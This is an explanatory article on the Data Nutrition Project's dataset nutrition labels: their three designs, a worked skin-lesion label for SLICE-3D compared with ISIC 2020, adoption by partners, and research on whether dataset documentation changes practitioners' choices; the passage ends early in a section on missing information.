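# The Data Nutrition Project since 2020: the third-generation dataset label, its tools and its adoption

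## What is a dataset nutrition label, and why was it redesigned?

A dataset nutrition label is a web page in a standard format that summarises what a dataset contains, what its makers meant it for and what risks it carries. The Data Nutrition Project, a small US nonprofit, makes these labels for datasets used to train artificial intelligence (AI). It took the idea from the nutrition facts panel on packaged food. The labels are meant for data practitioners, such as data scientists, who have to pick a dataset before building a model. The project has produced three designs: a prototype in 2018, a second generation in late 2020 and a third in 2022–23. The first redesign changed the label's purpose the most, replacing a general statistical profile of the dataset with warnings tied to particular uses.

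The label addresses a problem that begins in a model's training data. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error on a set of examples, so the model learns only the patterns those examples contain. If a collection of skin photographs includes few pictures of dark skin, mistakes on dark skin add little to the total error, and the finished model may keep making them. *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test in which leading models for classifying skin lesions did significantly worse on darker skin, probably because the training data under-represented patients who have it. Developers can easily miss this, since they often test a model on a held-back part of the same dataset, which has the same gap. Sometimes they can't measure the gap at all. *Colorimeter-Supervised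 Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (Benčević, Romić and colleagues, 2026) notes that public collections of dermatoscopic images (magnified close-ups of the skin) lack reliable records of skin tone, which limits fairness audits.

Complete data can also mislead. In the paper that introduced the prototype, *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) observe that many models use past answers to predict future ones. If prejudice shaped the past answers, the predictions will repeat it.

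The people who collected a dataset may know about such flaws, but someone else often trains the model, because downloading a dataset is usually faster and cheaper than collecting and annotating one. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine-learning researchers build and use datasets, retells the history of the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which researchers have used thousands of times as a practice exercise in classification. A few datasets also tend to account for a large share of reuse. In learning analytics, the study of data about students, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found this pattern among 286 uses of 172 open datasets across 204 papers.

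According to *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), publishers describe what a public dataset is for far more fully than how they collected and processed it, and they frequently provide nothing about those two stages. This is the information a newcomer to the dataset most needs.

### Where the project came from

Kasia Chmielinski, who co-founded the project and leads it, calls such material "found data". In Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project*, Chmielinski describes searching the web for lists of American surnames, finding plenty, and having no way to judge which of them to trust. By then they had been working on the problem for three years. (Chmielinski uses they/them pronouns.)

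The work began in the Assembly fellowship, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab ran together. The 2018 round had 21 fellows from companies, universities and civil society, including Chmielinski, then a technologist at the White House's US Digital Service. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort*, the programme consisted of two weeks of design and team-building, a course on the ethics of AI, and twelve weeks of development. In a 2024 interview on The Product Experience podcast, *AI ethics advice from former White House technologist*, Chmielinski said that news reports at the time focused on the harmful outputs of AI systems, while the fellows thought most of these reproduced faults in the training data, which hardly anyone was examining. The idea for the label came when one of the fellows turned over a box of cookies and noticed the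 nutrition label.

The Data Nutrition Project has stayed small. It had six team members in early 2021, according to Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Assembly announces 2021 Assembly Fellowship cohort* (2021), and its website listed nine in September 2024, not counting outside collaborators. It is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. Civic Intelligence's *Data Nutrition Project Inc*, a summary of the charity's tax returns, lists revenue of $40,000 in 2021 and $206,934 in 2024. In 2022 the charity paid contractors about $75,000 but paid no salaries, and its three officers worked without pay.

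### What food labels promise

A food label presents the same facts in the same layout on every package, so shoppers can compare products before buying. Holland and colleagues reviewed the evidence that this works. Congress made the US label compulsory for many foods in 1990. In one later survey, more than 80% of consumers said they looked at it when deciding what to buy or eat. In another, five years after the mandate, about a third said they had stopped buying some food because of what they read on it. Both figures are self-reported, and the review also mentions doubts in other research about whether the benefits justify the costs. A closer parallel to a dataset label may be the "privacy nutrition label", which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft designed to summarise a website's privacy policy. In user tests, people found information faster and more accurately with it than with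 other formats.

The founders sometimes hesitated over unlabeled food, and they also hoped that data practitioners might come to feel the same about undocumented data.

The comparison with food labels is weaker in two places. The law requires food makers to label their products, whereas the dataset label is voluntary. And a gram of salt is the same for every shopper, but a flaw in a dataset may ruin one project and not affect another. If a set of skin images has no record of skin tone, that is a serious worry for someone building a diagnostic tool but hardly matters to someone testing image-compression software. The 2018 prototype made little allowance for these differences in use.

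### The 2018 prototype

Holland and colleagues built the prototype from seven modules, which a label's author could combine to suit the dataset. They tried it on Dollars for Docs, a database in which the newsroom ProPublica compiled payments from drug and medical-device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015.

Three of the modules were descriptive. They covered metadata (information about the dataset, such as its file format, size and licence), its provenance, and the meaning of each column. The other four were statistical:

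- The statistics module summarised each column, showing for instance which drug appeared most often.
- Pair plots let the reader choose two columns and see how they varied together, such as the recipient's state and the amount of the payment.
- A probabilistic model generated synthetic data, so that a reader could explore cases with few real records, such as payments connected with a rarely mentioned drug.
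- "Ground truth" correlations compared the dataset with an outside source, here the 2010 US census by zip code.

The census comparison is an example of what the designers wanted the label to reveal. It showed a slight positive correlation between payments and white zip codes, and a slight negative one for rural zip codes. Neither correlation proves anything improper, but a modeller who saw them would know that the payment column also carried some information about race and location, and that a model could learn from it.

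The founders ran an anonymous online survey to show that practitioners needed such help. 74% of respondents said their organisation had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model, and 59% relied mainly on experience and self-directed learning. Holland and colleagues concede that the survey reached few people and leaned towards Americans and Europeans in the private sector. The prototype handled only tables, and they tested it only on datasets of under 10,000 rows.

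### What practitioners told the project

After the launch, the team asked dataset owners, data scientists, analysts and product managers for feedback. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2020) report three main points in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*. They presented the paper at a workshop of NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference, but posted it on the preprint server arXiv only in January 2022, so some later work dates it to 2022.

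The first point was that a single static label can't be relevant to everyone who uses a dataset, because people can build many kinds of systems on the same data. Practitioners also said that many of them wanted to address problems in their data but lacked the time, the expertise or a tool for finding the relevant information. Finally, they usually start with a use case, a practical question or task they want the data for, and look for anything that might interfere with it rather than browsing.

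The paper doesn't say how many people the team consulted or how it chose them, so it is hard to know how widely practitioners hold these views. They are plausible, though, and Chmielinski and colleagues cite other research that was moving towards tailored information about data. Chmielinski pointed out a simpler weakness of the prototype in the podcast interview. Data scientists learn to run basic statistics quickly themselves, but they can't compute how someone filled in the missing values or who paid for the collection. By that reasoning, much of what the prototype's statistical modules did was work its readers could do unaided.

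### The second-generation label

The redesigned label is an interactive web page with three panes. The project built the first examples with outside partners, using state-level figures from the COVID Tracking Project, New York housing data from the tenants' group JustFix.nyc, and two sets of melanoma images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC).

The overview pane opens first and is meant for a glance. Its main feature is a row of badges, small icons that each answer one standard question. The Data Nutrition Project's *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, a page of questions and answers on its website as of September 2024, lists nine. Five of them give a yes or a no:

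- whether the data went through a quality review
- whether it went through an ethical review
- whether it is about people
- whether it has records at the level of individuals
- whether it includes information about subpopulations

The remaining badges show the type of licence (commercial or non-commercial), the kind of funder, how often the publisher updates the data, and whether the data comes from one source or several. A badge is quick to read but gives little detail. For example, "Ethical review: yes" doesn't show who did the reviewing or what they found.

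The second pane, "Use Cases & Alerts", is the main new feature. A reader selects a use case and then a "prediction", the statistical task that would serve it (the website calls this a modelling objective). On the label for the ISIC 2018 skin images, one task is "Identify diagnosis in lesion images". The page then shows alerts for that choice about issues or restrictions an outsider might not notice, along with milder notes headed "FYI". Choosing a different task may change what appears. Some alerts also have a "Potentials for Harm" tag, which shows the communities or domains they concern.

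The label's colours show whether a problem has a known remedy. Red means that the label's author knows of no way to fix or work around the problem, yellow means that there is a way, and green marks an FYI, which needs no remedy. The project gives missing data as an example of red and licence restrictions as an example of yellow, since users can deal with the restrictions by obeying the licence. The missing-data example is debatable because statisticians have several methods for estimating missing values, though none can recover the unrecorded data. The colours are also easy to misread because they don't show how much damage a problem could do. A trivial problem with no known remedy would be red, and a serious one with a remedy would be yellow.

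Chmielinski's article for Consumer Reports describes a warning on the label for taxbills.nyc, an open dataset about New York housing. For users who want to predict how many rent-stabilised flats the city has, the label warns that some of the counts are estimates and explains how to identify them so that users can remove them. Under the project's colour rule, that remedy would make the alert yellow. Chmielinski compares the new design to the allergen warnings on food, which save a shopper with an allergy from reading the whole list of ingredients.

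This pane addresses all three complaints. The display changes with the reader's purpose, it starts from the question the reader already has, and the label's author has already done the searching. The author writes the use cases, predictions and alerts by hand; for the first labels, the project did this with dataset owners and subject experts. The project describes the listed use cases as common ones and advises anyone with a different purpose to consult an expert. The label therefore helps least with unusual uses, a gap the 2020 paper acknowledges.

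The third pane, "Dataset Info", contains fuller written answers under the headings description, composition, provenance, collection and management. Many of its questions come straight from the datasheet, a longer question-and-answer document that Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Writing a datasheet is partly meant to make a dataset's creators reflect on their choices, so Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not want the process automated. The label turns much of the same information into badges and alerts for readers in a hurry, sorts the alerts by intended use, and generates most of the FYI notes automatically from the answers in the third pane.

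Li and colleagues call the label more digestible than a datasheet, but they report no test with readers, and two of them belong to the project. The 2020 paper also did not include a trial of the new design against the old one, so the case for the redesign is based on what practitioners told the team.

The second-generation label also dropped the prototype's quantitative modules, including the census comparison that had linked payments to race and place. Chmielinski and colleagues expected to bring such measures back in a later version. The third generation appeared in 2022–23, but in late 2025 Li and colleagues still described quantitative summaries as work in progress.

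## What does the third-generation label show, and how is one made?

The third-generation label is a web page with four panes. According to Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project*, a page about Chmielinski's fellowship project there, an "About the Label" bar runs across the top, "Metadata" fills the left side, and the right side has a "Use Case Matrix" above "Inference Risks". On its website, as of September 2024, the Data Nutrition Project explains that it further adjusted the label for data scientists who already have a purpose in mind when they look for a dataset.

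### What a reader learns from each pane

The top bar introduces the label. The metadata pane gives background on the dataset, so readers would naturally look there for how the publisher cleaned, managed and curated the data. Cleaning can change what a model learns. For example, if a publisher deletes every blurred photograph, a model trained on the rest may fail on blurred ones.

The label also shows whether the data had an ethical or technical review and whether it includes subpopulations, such as age or ethnic groups. A developer needs these groups in the data to measure a model's accuracy for each one. Badges again show some of this information at a glance.

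The label's use case matrix covers the uses the dataset's publisher intended, other known uses, and high-risk uses. Separating intended uses from other known uses is helpful because a common use may still be unwise.

The last pane lists inference risks, which are ways someone could draw wrong or harmful conclusions from the data. Each risk has a colour, and readers can expand an item to see the reasons for its rating.

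### What changed from the second generation

The third-generation label has separate panes for uses and risks and explicitly identifies which uses are risky, whereas the second-generation label showed alerts for the use a reader selected.

The colours have also changed meaning. They used to show whether a problem had a known remedy, but in the 2025 label that Li and colleagues describe, they show the level of concern. Green means safe, yellow means risky and gray means unknown. Anyone who learned the old scheme could easily misread a yellow mark on a new label.

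The colours now give some idea of how serious a problem is. Gray is useful too, because a label's author often can't tell whether a dataset has a particular flaw, and a blank or green mark would hide that uncertainty. But the colours no longer show whether a remedy exists, so readers have to look for that in the explanation.

The design of the third-generation label dates from 2022, according to the caption of its picture on the project's website. Consumer Reports announced a launch planned for early 2023, together with a beta version of the Label Maker, the web form for building labels. Its page already called the label "now in its third generation" before the launch, which is consistent with the 2022 date.

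The Label Maker was overdue by then, as Chmielinski and colleagues had planned a "form-like tool" for 2021. In the meantime, the Data Nutrition Project advised people who wanted a label to build their own using its published method or to propose a collaboration. As of September 2024, it had released the code for the label but not for the Label Maker.

### How Li and colleagues made the SLICE-3D label

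Li and colleagues followed one label from the first answers to publication. The label describes SLICE-3D, a set of skin-lesion images that *The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) documents in detail. The images come from whole-body scans. A patient stands in a pod with 92 fixed cameras, and software finds the lesions on the visible skin and crops a 15-millimetre square around each one. The dataset contains 401,059 crops from 1,042 patients at seven centres, in New York, Barcelona, Basel, Brisbane, Sydney, Vienna and Athens.

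ISIC, the skin-imaging collaboration involved in two of the project's earlier labels, used the dataset in a 2024 competition to build models that distinguish malignant from benign lesions. The competition drew more than 79,000 submissions, so a flaw in the dataset could have affected many models.

To make the label, Li and colleagues answered the Label Maker's roughly 60 standard questions. These cover who owns the data, its licence, how the publisher collected and annotated it, ethical review, intended uses and known risks. Some questions appear only after certain answers, so the total varies a little between datasets. That may be why *Data Tools*, a guide to the Label Maker on the Data x Direction blog, gives a total of only 51, though the form may also have changed.

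The answers came from the published description of SLICE-3D, the metadata on the competition platform Kaggle, and correspondence with the dataset's curators. The correspondence matters most to an outsider, since a curator may know things that aren't in the published documents.

Two board-certified dermatologists who also do research on clinical AI then reviewed the draft. In remote working sessions, they went over the answers and pointed out what would matter clinically to someone building a lesion classifier. Li and colleagues revised the label repeatedly until they had addressed all the comments. The Data Nutrition Project then approved the final version, and the label became public.

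These checks were for accuracy and don't amount to an independent audit. The paper's authors include two members of the Data Nutrition Project, as well as Allan Halpern and Veronica Rotemberg, who helped to publish SLICE-3D. Halpern and Rotemberg's involvement probably made the label better informed, but it also means people with a stake in the dataset helped to judge it.

### What the label flagged

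Li and colleagues report several limitations. The figures that Kurtansky and colleagues give for the dataset show how large some of them are.

SLICE-3D does not record skin tone. The centres used existing scans, which Kurtansky and colleagues say made it impossible to document skin tone afterwards. The metadata includes the scanner software's colour measurements for the skin around each lesion, so a user could try to estimate skin tone, but differences in lighting between the centres would distort the estimate.

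Only 393 of the 401,059 images, about one in a thousand, show a cancer. A model that called every image benign would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every cancer, so developers can't rely on accuracy alone to judge a model trained on this data.

The malignant images cover melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Rarer cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma are absent, so a model trained on the images has no examples of them to learn from.

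The crops average 133 by 133 pixels. Kurtansky and colleagues present them as comparable to smartphone images, but Li and colleagues rate the resolution as low even beside modern smartphone photographs. The label therefore describes the resolution more cautiously than the dataset's own documentation does.

**Hidden proxies.** A proxy is a feature that stands in for something else, and a model can depend on one without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues don't give an example, but the dataset's figures suggest one. Over 99% of the images taken in ordinary white light came from New York, while the other centres almost always used cross-polarised light, which reduces glare. New York's images also have a higher rate of cancer, about 0.13% compared with 0.08% elsewhere. A model could therefore learn to treat white light as a sign of cancer, when it actually indicates where the image was taken.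 The 2018 prototype had a module for measuring such links, but the current label relies on its author to suspect them.

Li and colleagues also mention that some populations may be under-represented. Their summary doesn't mention that almost none of the "benign" lesions were biopsied, a weakness that Kurtansky and colleagues acknowledge. A dermatologist saw these lesions during a full-body examination and found no cause for concern, so the dataset's makers assumed they were harmless. That is reasonable for most moles, but any cancer the dermatologist missed would be labelled benign in the training data.

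Given these limitations, the label recommends the dataset for uses such as training triage tools on images taken without a dermatoscope (a lit magnifying lens that dermatologists hold against the skin). Triage tools pick out the lesions a specialist should see. The label cautions against using the data to diagnose rare types of lesion and deploying the resulting models on people with darker skin.

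This advice is hard to follow because a triage app for the public will receive photographs from people of every skin tone, so the recommended use will often include the discouraged one. A developer would have to restrict who can use the app or find other data on darker skin.

### Choosing between SLICE-3D and ISIC 2020

Someone building a triage tool for photographs that patients take with their phones might consider SLICE-3D. ISIC's 2020 dataset is an obvious alternative, and it has a label in the same format. Li and colleagues suggest comparing the two labels section by section. The table compares the datasets using the fuller figures in Kurtansky and colleagues and in Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues (2021), *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*.

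| | SLICE-3D | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of image | Crops from whole-body scans | Close-ups through a dermatoscope |
| Images and patients | 401,059 images, 1,042 patients | 33,126 images, 2,056 patients |
| Average image size | About 18,000 pixels | About 12.7 million pixels |
| Malignant images | 393 (0.1%), three types of cancer | 584 (1.8%), melanoma only |
| Benign images | Most visible lesions over 2.5 mm | Mainly lesions that clinicians chose to photograph |
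| Skin tone | No record | No record; darker skin probably under-represented |
| Licence | Non-commercial, with a less restricted subset | Non-commercial |

ISIC 2020's images are larger, but they show details that an ordinary phone can't capture. Some were taken with smartphones, but with a dermatoscope attached. Li and colleagues conclude that models trained on ISIC 2020 may suit dermatologists who use a dermatoscope, while models trained on SLICE-3D may be more useful for triage from patients' photographs.

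The benign images support the same conclusion. Clinicians tend to photograph lesions that already look suspicious, and Rotemberg and colleagues deliberately selected benign lesions that could pass for melanoma. A patient with a phone may photograph any mole. SLICE-3D has far more images of ordinary moles, so a model trained on it is more likely to learn not to flag them.

ISIC 2020 has more melanomas, with 584 against 157. A developer might want to combine the two sets to get more examples. In *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Christopoulos, Spanos and colleagues (2025) write that pooling datasets can ease the shortage of malignant images, but warn that differences in image type and metadata make it hard to do well.

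The licence could settle the choice for a company. Both full datasets are for non-commercial use only, but four of the seven SLICE-3D centres allowed commercial use of their images, which ISIC distributes as a separate set. By the centres' counts, this set contains 217,477 images, of which 294 show a cancer. A company using it would therefore lose nearly half of SLICE-3D's images but only a quarter of those that show a cancer.

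Whichever set the developer chooses, the lack of skin-tone records remains a problem.

### What the developer still has to test

A reader can tell from the label that SLICE-3D is the closer match, but not how well a model trained on it will perform on a phone. The 2024 competition results give some indication. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) analyses the winning model, which had an AUC of 0.967. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen lesion from the non-cancer group, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect.

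The winning model had more information than a phone could provide. Besides the images, it used basic facts such as the patient's age, measurements from the scanner's proprietary software, and comparisons with the patient's other lesions. When the researchers limited it to the images, the AUC fell to 0.922. The practical difference is larger than it looks from the AUC. To catch 80% of the cancers, specialists using the full model would examine about 51 lesions for each cancer they found, compared with about 143 using images alone.

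Kurtansky and colleagues still consider the image-only version a strong baseline for smartphone photographs. However, they tested it on crops from the same kind of scanner, which has fixed cameras and controlled lighting, whereas patients hold their phones at varying distances and in varying light.

Christopoulos and colleagues trained their model on the scanner crops in SLICE-3D, then adapted its first layers to each new dataset before testing it there. One of those datasets was PAD-UFES-20, a collection of 2,298 smartphone images. Someone building a phone tool would probably need a similar step.

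Even a well-adapted model may behave differently with new patients. The competition models also used the hospital's name to make their predictions, which doesn't help at other hospitals. Kurtansky and colleagues advise re-testing the models on local patients before using them in a new setting, and recalibrating them if necessary. For a phone tool, that would mean collecting photographs from its likely users, biopsy results for the suspicious lesions, and a record of each person's skin tone.

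## Who has used the labels, and have they made a difference?

At least four datasets have a third-generation label. Other organisations took advice from the Data Nutrition Project or borrowed some of its questions, and some teachers use the label in class. It is much less clear whether any of this has led people to choose or build better datasets. The best evidence about the label itself is one collaborator's account, and the few experiments in this area tested other kinds of documentation.

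### Which datasets have a label

| Dataset | Contents | Who made the label | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxBills NYC | Counts of rent-stabilised flats in New York buildings | Probably the project itself | Before the launch planned for early 2023 |
| ISIC 2020 | Skin lesions seen through a dermatoscope | Unknown | Before November 2025 |
| LAION-5B | Images paired with text | Unknown | Before November 2025 |
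| SLICE-3D | Skin-lesion crops from whole-body scans | Li and colleagues | 2024 or 2025 |

Consumer Reports pictured the TaxBills label on its page about the project, and Li and colleagues link to the other three. Neither source gives the total number of labels, and the Data Nutrition Project's website didn't either as of September 2024. The total is probably higher than four, because Li and colleagues mention LAION-5B as one example of "several" labelled datasets outside healthcare.

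Three of the four come from skin imaging and New York housing, fields where the project already had partners in 2020. Developers have used the fourth, LAION-5B, to train large models that handle both images and text, so it is the kind of dataset the project had in mind when it announced a library of labels for "high-impact" training data.

However, LAION, which published the dataset, withdrew the original LAION-5B from the public web on 19 December 2023, after a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory had examined it closely (LAION, 2024). LAION then worked with child-protection organisations on a way to find and remove illegal content, and has since released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. A label for the original can still help someone who has an old copy or wants to know what an existing model was trained on, but a developer choosing a dataset today would need a label for the replacement.

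### What each data publisher adopted

In the December 2024 interview with The Product Experience, Chmielinski named the UN, Microsoft Research and "various places at Harvard" as partners. Some partners used the project's whole set of questions, while others added parts of it to documentation they already had. Chmielinski didn't say which partners did which.

**Memorial Sloan Kettering**, a New York cancer hospital, has used the labels most fully, with complete labels for the two skin-image datasets in the table. It is also a partner in the work. The project's website lists Veronica Rotemberg, a dermatologist there who leads ISIC's working group on AI, as a research collaborator. An undated Harvard Kennedy School case study from the time of the second-generation label also credits the project with labels on melanoma and rare diseases, made with a group of hospitals, but doesn't name the rare-disease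 datasets.

The project's website lists a collaboration on Microsoft Research's *ASL Citizen* but doesn't describe what came of it. The dataset contains 83,399 videos of 2,731 American Sign Language signs, performed by 52 people. Microsoft released it in June 2023 with a datasheet that doesn't mention a nutrition label.

The datasheet covers much of what a label would. For example, it reports ethical reviews at Microsoft and Boston University, and it rules out using the videos to build technology meant to replace sign-language interpreters. The project took many of the label's questions from the datasheet format, so this overlap doesn't show that Microsoft borrowed from the project.

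A label might have prevented a contradiction in the datasheet. In one answer, Microsoft says it provides a file with demographic information about each signer, because this could be useful for studying fairness. In another, it says it does not release individual demographics, to protect the signers' privacy. A developer who wants to compare a model's accuracy for men and women can't tell which answer is right. A label has a badge that shows whether the data includes subpopulations, so its author would have had to settle on one answer.

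The **Humanitarian Data Exchange** is a UN platform where aid organisations share data about crises. The project's website lists *Quality Measures for Humanitarian Data*, a 2023 publication produced with the platform. Judging by the title, the platform received advice on assessing data rather than finished labels. Chmielinski has also advised two parts of the UN on data quality, as "a team of one" who helps existing teams adopt practices from universities and industry. Consumer Reports described the label as already in use for humanitarian work, but none of the four confirmed labels covers a humanitarian dataset.

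### Plans without a known result

According to the Kennedy School case study, the project was also developing 10 to 20 labels for Harvard datasets that researchers and companies often use as benchmarks. None of the four confirmed labels is for a Harvard dataset. The case study also describes work with AI Global and the World Economic Forum on a certification for "healthy AI", and with the organisation Humans in the Loop on problems that biased datasets cause for refugees.

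In 2023 Chmielinski won a fellowship at Stanford for people working on technology and racial equity. The proposal, *Building "Dataset Nutrition Labels" for common race and ethnicity datasets*, was to label often-cited datasets that people use for purposes from policy recommendations to voter outreach. Chmielinski also planned to use those labels in conversations with data practitioners, policymakers and communities about the effects of flawed data.

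Demographic data is a good subject for a label because developers need it to test systems for bias, but collecting it puts people's privacy at risk. According to *Kasia Chmielinski*, a November 2023 Stanford PACS interview, Chmielinski hoped to write guidelines for balancing bias testing and privacy, focused particularly on Asian American and Pacific Islander communities.

Chmielinski did not report any finished labels in the interview. They said that debates about regulating AI had grown rapidly since the launch of ChatGPT and had drawn attention away from the research. They wanted to discuss demographic data while "everyone else is talking about generative AI". They also offered to bring work to the other fellows for comment once there was something to show. Labels may have followed later in the fellowship, but none of the four confirmed labels is for a race or ethnicity dataset.

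### Teaching, workshops and paid services

The team designed the label for people choosing data and hadn't expected teachers to take it up. In the podcast interview, Chmielinski said that "a number of curricula" now use it to teach data science students what a good dataset looks like and how to build one. Chmielinski didn't name the courses or say how many students they reach. The project also gives lectures and workshops for students.

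The label is plausibly useful in teaching. Students can calculate an average without asking who paid for the data or which people are missing from it, and the label draws their attention to those questions. A class can also benefit from filling one in even if nobody outside the class reads it.

Some of the project's workshops are for people with no technical background. The project's website describes one called "Demystifying AI", in which participants act as an algorithm and then discuss how the process passes on bias. The project has run it at conferences and for community organisers, and recommends it to designers and project managers who work in technology but don't write code. The website's list of outreach for 2023 includes Penn Law School's Policy Lab on AI and Bias and a summer institute in computational social science run by Howard University and the research company Mathematica.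 The website gives no attendance figures or before-and-after test results.

The project has tried to reach the public in other ways. Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation, mentions a children's book and a podcast among the project's educational work. In November 2023 Chmielinski was still gathering stories for a podcast that would cover "zombie datasets", harmful datasets that people keep reusing, such as the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset.

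The project also sells its expertise. As of September 2024, its website offered three services:

- "Label-as-a-Service", in which the project helps an organisation build a certified label for a dataset it owns
- consulting on how to work the label's questions into the collection of data, so that problems come up before the dataset is finished
- training workshops for organisations, from small technical teams to large groups without technical knowledge

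The website doesn't name any customers for these services, and a label for a company's private dataset might never become public. Paid work could therefore have produced labels that outsiders don't know about.

Awards and grants are easier to document than use of the labels, but they show recognition rather than use. The project won Ars Electronica's 2022 Award for Digital Humanity for its second-generation label. Two grants in 2023 funded work on auditing rather than making labels. The Burroughs Wellcome Fund supported work with Rotemberg on a way to audit medical AI, and the Mozilla Foundation paid for a closed meeting of experts on AI auditing.

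### Did labels improve the data at Sloan Kettering?

When the podcast's host asked whether the label had solved any problems, Chmielinski described a doctor at Memorial Sloan Kettering who builds collections of skin images. The doctor had told the team that her datasets had improved since she began making labels. Answering the label's questions, she had realized that she should have made some decisions differently, and she changed them when she next updated the data.

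The project first intended the label to help people who choose datasets, but here it helped someone who makes them. If the effect is real, it could matter more than the intended benefit, because a better dataset helps everyone who uses it, including people who never read the label's warnings.

The evidence is weak, though. Chmielinski was retelling what one collaborator had said, and both had reason to think well of the label. The story leaves out which datasets improved, what changed and how anyone measured quality. The doctor may also have learned from experience, or from the growing criticism of skin-image datasets in those years.

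The hospital's public datasets don't show clearly whether the labels made a difference. ISIC already had second-generation labels for two of its datasets in 2020, and SLICE-3D followed in 2024. SLICE-3D is better in one respect, since it includes most visible lesions rather than mainly those that clinicians chose to photograph. But that improvement came with the whole-body scanner and may have had nothing to do with the label. According to Chmielinski, the doctor knew that skin-image collections represent the range of skin colours poorly. SLICE-3D doesn't record skin tone, so it is hard to tell whether it represents that range any better.

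Li and colleagues write that the label's direct impact on the choice of datasets and the performance of models "remains underexplored", and they call for research on how people use labels in practice. Around the start of 2023, Consumer Reports announced that the project's next steps would include user research with data scientists. Almost three years later, Li and colleagues, who include two members of the project, cite no results from that research.

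This gap is common in the field. In *From Reflection to Repair*, Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation and found that they were often unclear about what value documentation has in practice. This lack of clarity makes it hard to test whether documentation succeeds.

### What studies of other documentation suggest

A label can affect someone's choice only if it fits the way people search for data. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resource Rational Dataset Search Interfaces*, surveyed 41 people who work with data and interviewed 10 of them. They screened datasets using whatever information was easy to get, then checked the promising ones more carefully. What they checked depended on the task. They settled for a dataset whose remaining flaws they could accept, and rarely looked for the best possible one.

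The label's design fits these habits. Badges suit the first quick screening, the explanations suit the closer check, and the use case matrix allows for differences between tasks. The risk is that someone who screens on badges may stop there. This could mislead a reader of the second-generation label for New York's tax bills, the Data Nutrition Project's *TaxBills NYC Dataset (joined.csv)*. One badge marks the data as not about people, because each record describes a building. Yet the same page includes an alert for racial bias, and one of the label's suggested uses is finding where gentrification is happening, which is a question about people.

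Liu and colleagues also reanalysed recordings of 36 people using an AI assistant that finds data and drafts an answer from it. The participants put most of their effort into checking whether the assistant had used the data faithfully. They were less consistent about checking how the data was collected or whether it was complete. A label covers both, but someone working through an assistant may never open a separate web page, so the label would probably have to appear inside the tool. Liu and colleagues did not test labels, and they caution against treating their two studies as a controlled comparison.

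*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) reports that detailed explanations of a system's training data increased participants' trust in the system and their sense that they understood it and that it was fair. Participants preferred the detailed versions even though these took more mental effort. Revealing the detail in stages did little to reduce that effort, but participants felt they learned more that way.

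The third-generation label also shows detail in stages: readers expand an item to see the reasons for a rating. Anik and Bunt's results suggest that the project shouldn't cut those explanations to shorten the label. But they measured what people felt, and more trust isn't always a good result, because an accurate label for a poor dataset should make a developer trust the dataset less.

An older experiment comes closer to measuring what practitioners do. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it. Each had about 25 minutes to plan whether and how to use a set of face photographs for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted a system to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Boyd deliberately chose an unbalanced set, in which about 89% of the pictures appeared to show white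 people and 71% men.

Boyd gave a datasheet to 11 of the participants, selected at random, and asked everyone to think aloud as they worked. Ten of the 11 read at least some of it, and seven of those ten raised an ethical problem before anyone asked about ethics. Four of the 12 participants without a datasheet did so. The other eight mentioned a problem in the interview afterwards, five of them only when Boyd asked directly.

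The difference favors the datasheet, but the groups were small. If the datasheet had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in five (Fisher's exact test). Boyd also points out that the sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, so race and policing may already have been on participants' minds. That could have raised the numbers in both groups.

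The datasheet stated that the photographs came from a source whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to this use. Some participants may simply have picked up on these statements. The datasheet would still have succeeded, but only because its author already knew about the flaws and wrote them down.

Boyd considered several kinds of documentation before choosing the datasheet, and classed the 2018 nutrition label as a technical report rather than a document in everyday language. The current label is more like a datasheet than that prototype was, so Boyd's result applies better to it. The current label is also shorter and uses colour, which could make warnings easier to notice or encourage people to skip the reasons behind them.

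The experiment can't show whether a label would change someone's choice of dataset, because each participant received only one dataset. Participants also only made a plan, so it is unknown whether those who noticed a problem would have built a better model.

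## What is hard about writing a label, and how has the project responded?

A label depends on answers that may be missing, slow to collect or open to dispute. In 2020 Chmielinski and colleagues listed three problems they expected: datasets that change after labelling, private datasets the project couldn't inspect, and how to balance written description with statistics. Five years later Li and colleagues added missing metadata, the labour of making a label, and differences between labels caused by personal judgement. The Data Nutrition Project has made labels easier to produce since 2020, but it had not automated the work by late 2025. As of September 2024 it had not published how it checks labels.

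### Missing information

Dataset publishers tend to leave out some of the facts a label needs. Public dataset pages rarely name a funder, according to *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*. Only a couple of the pages in that study warned against particular uses, and none analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it.

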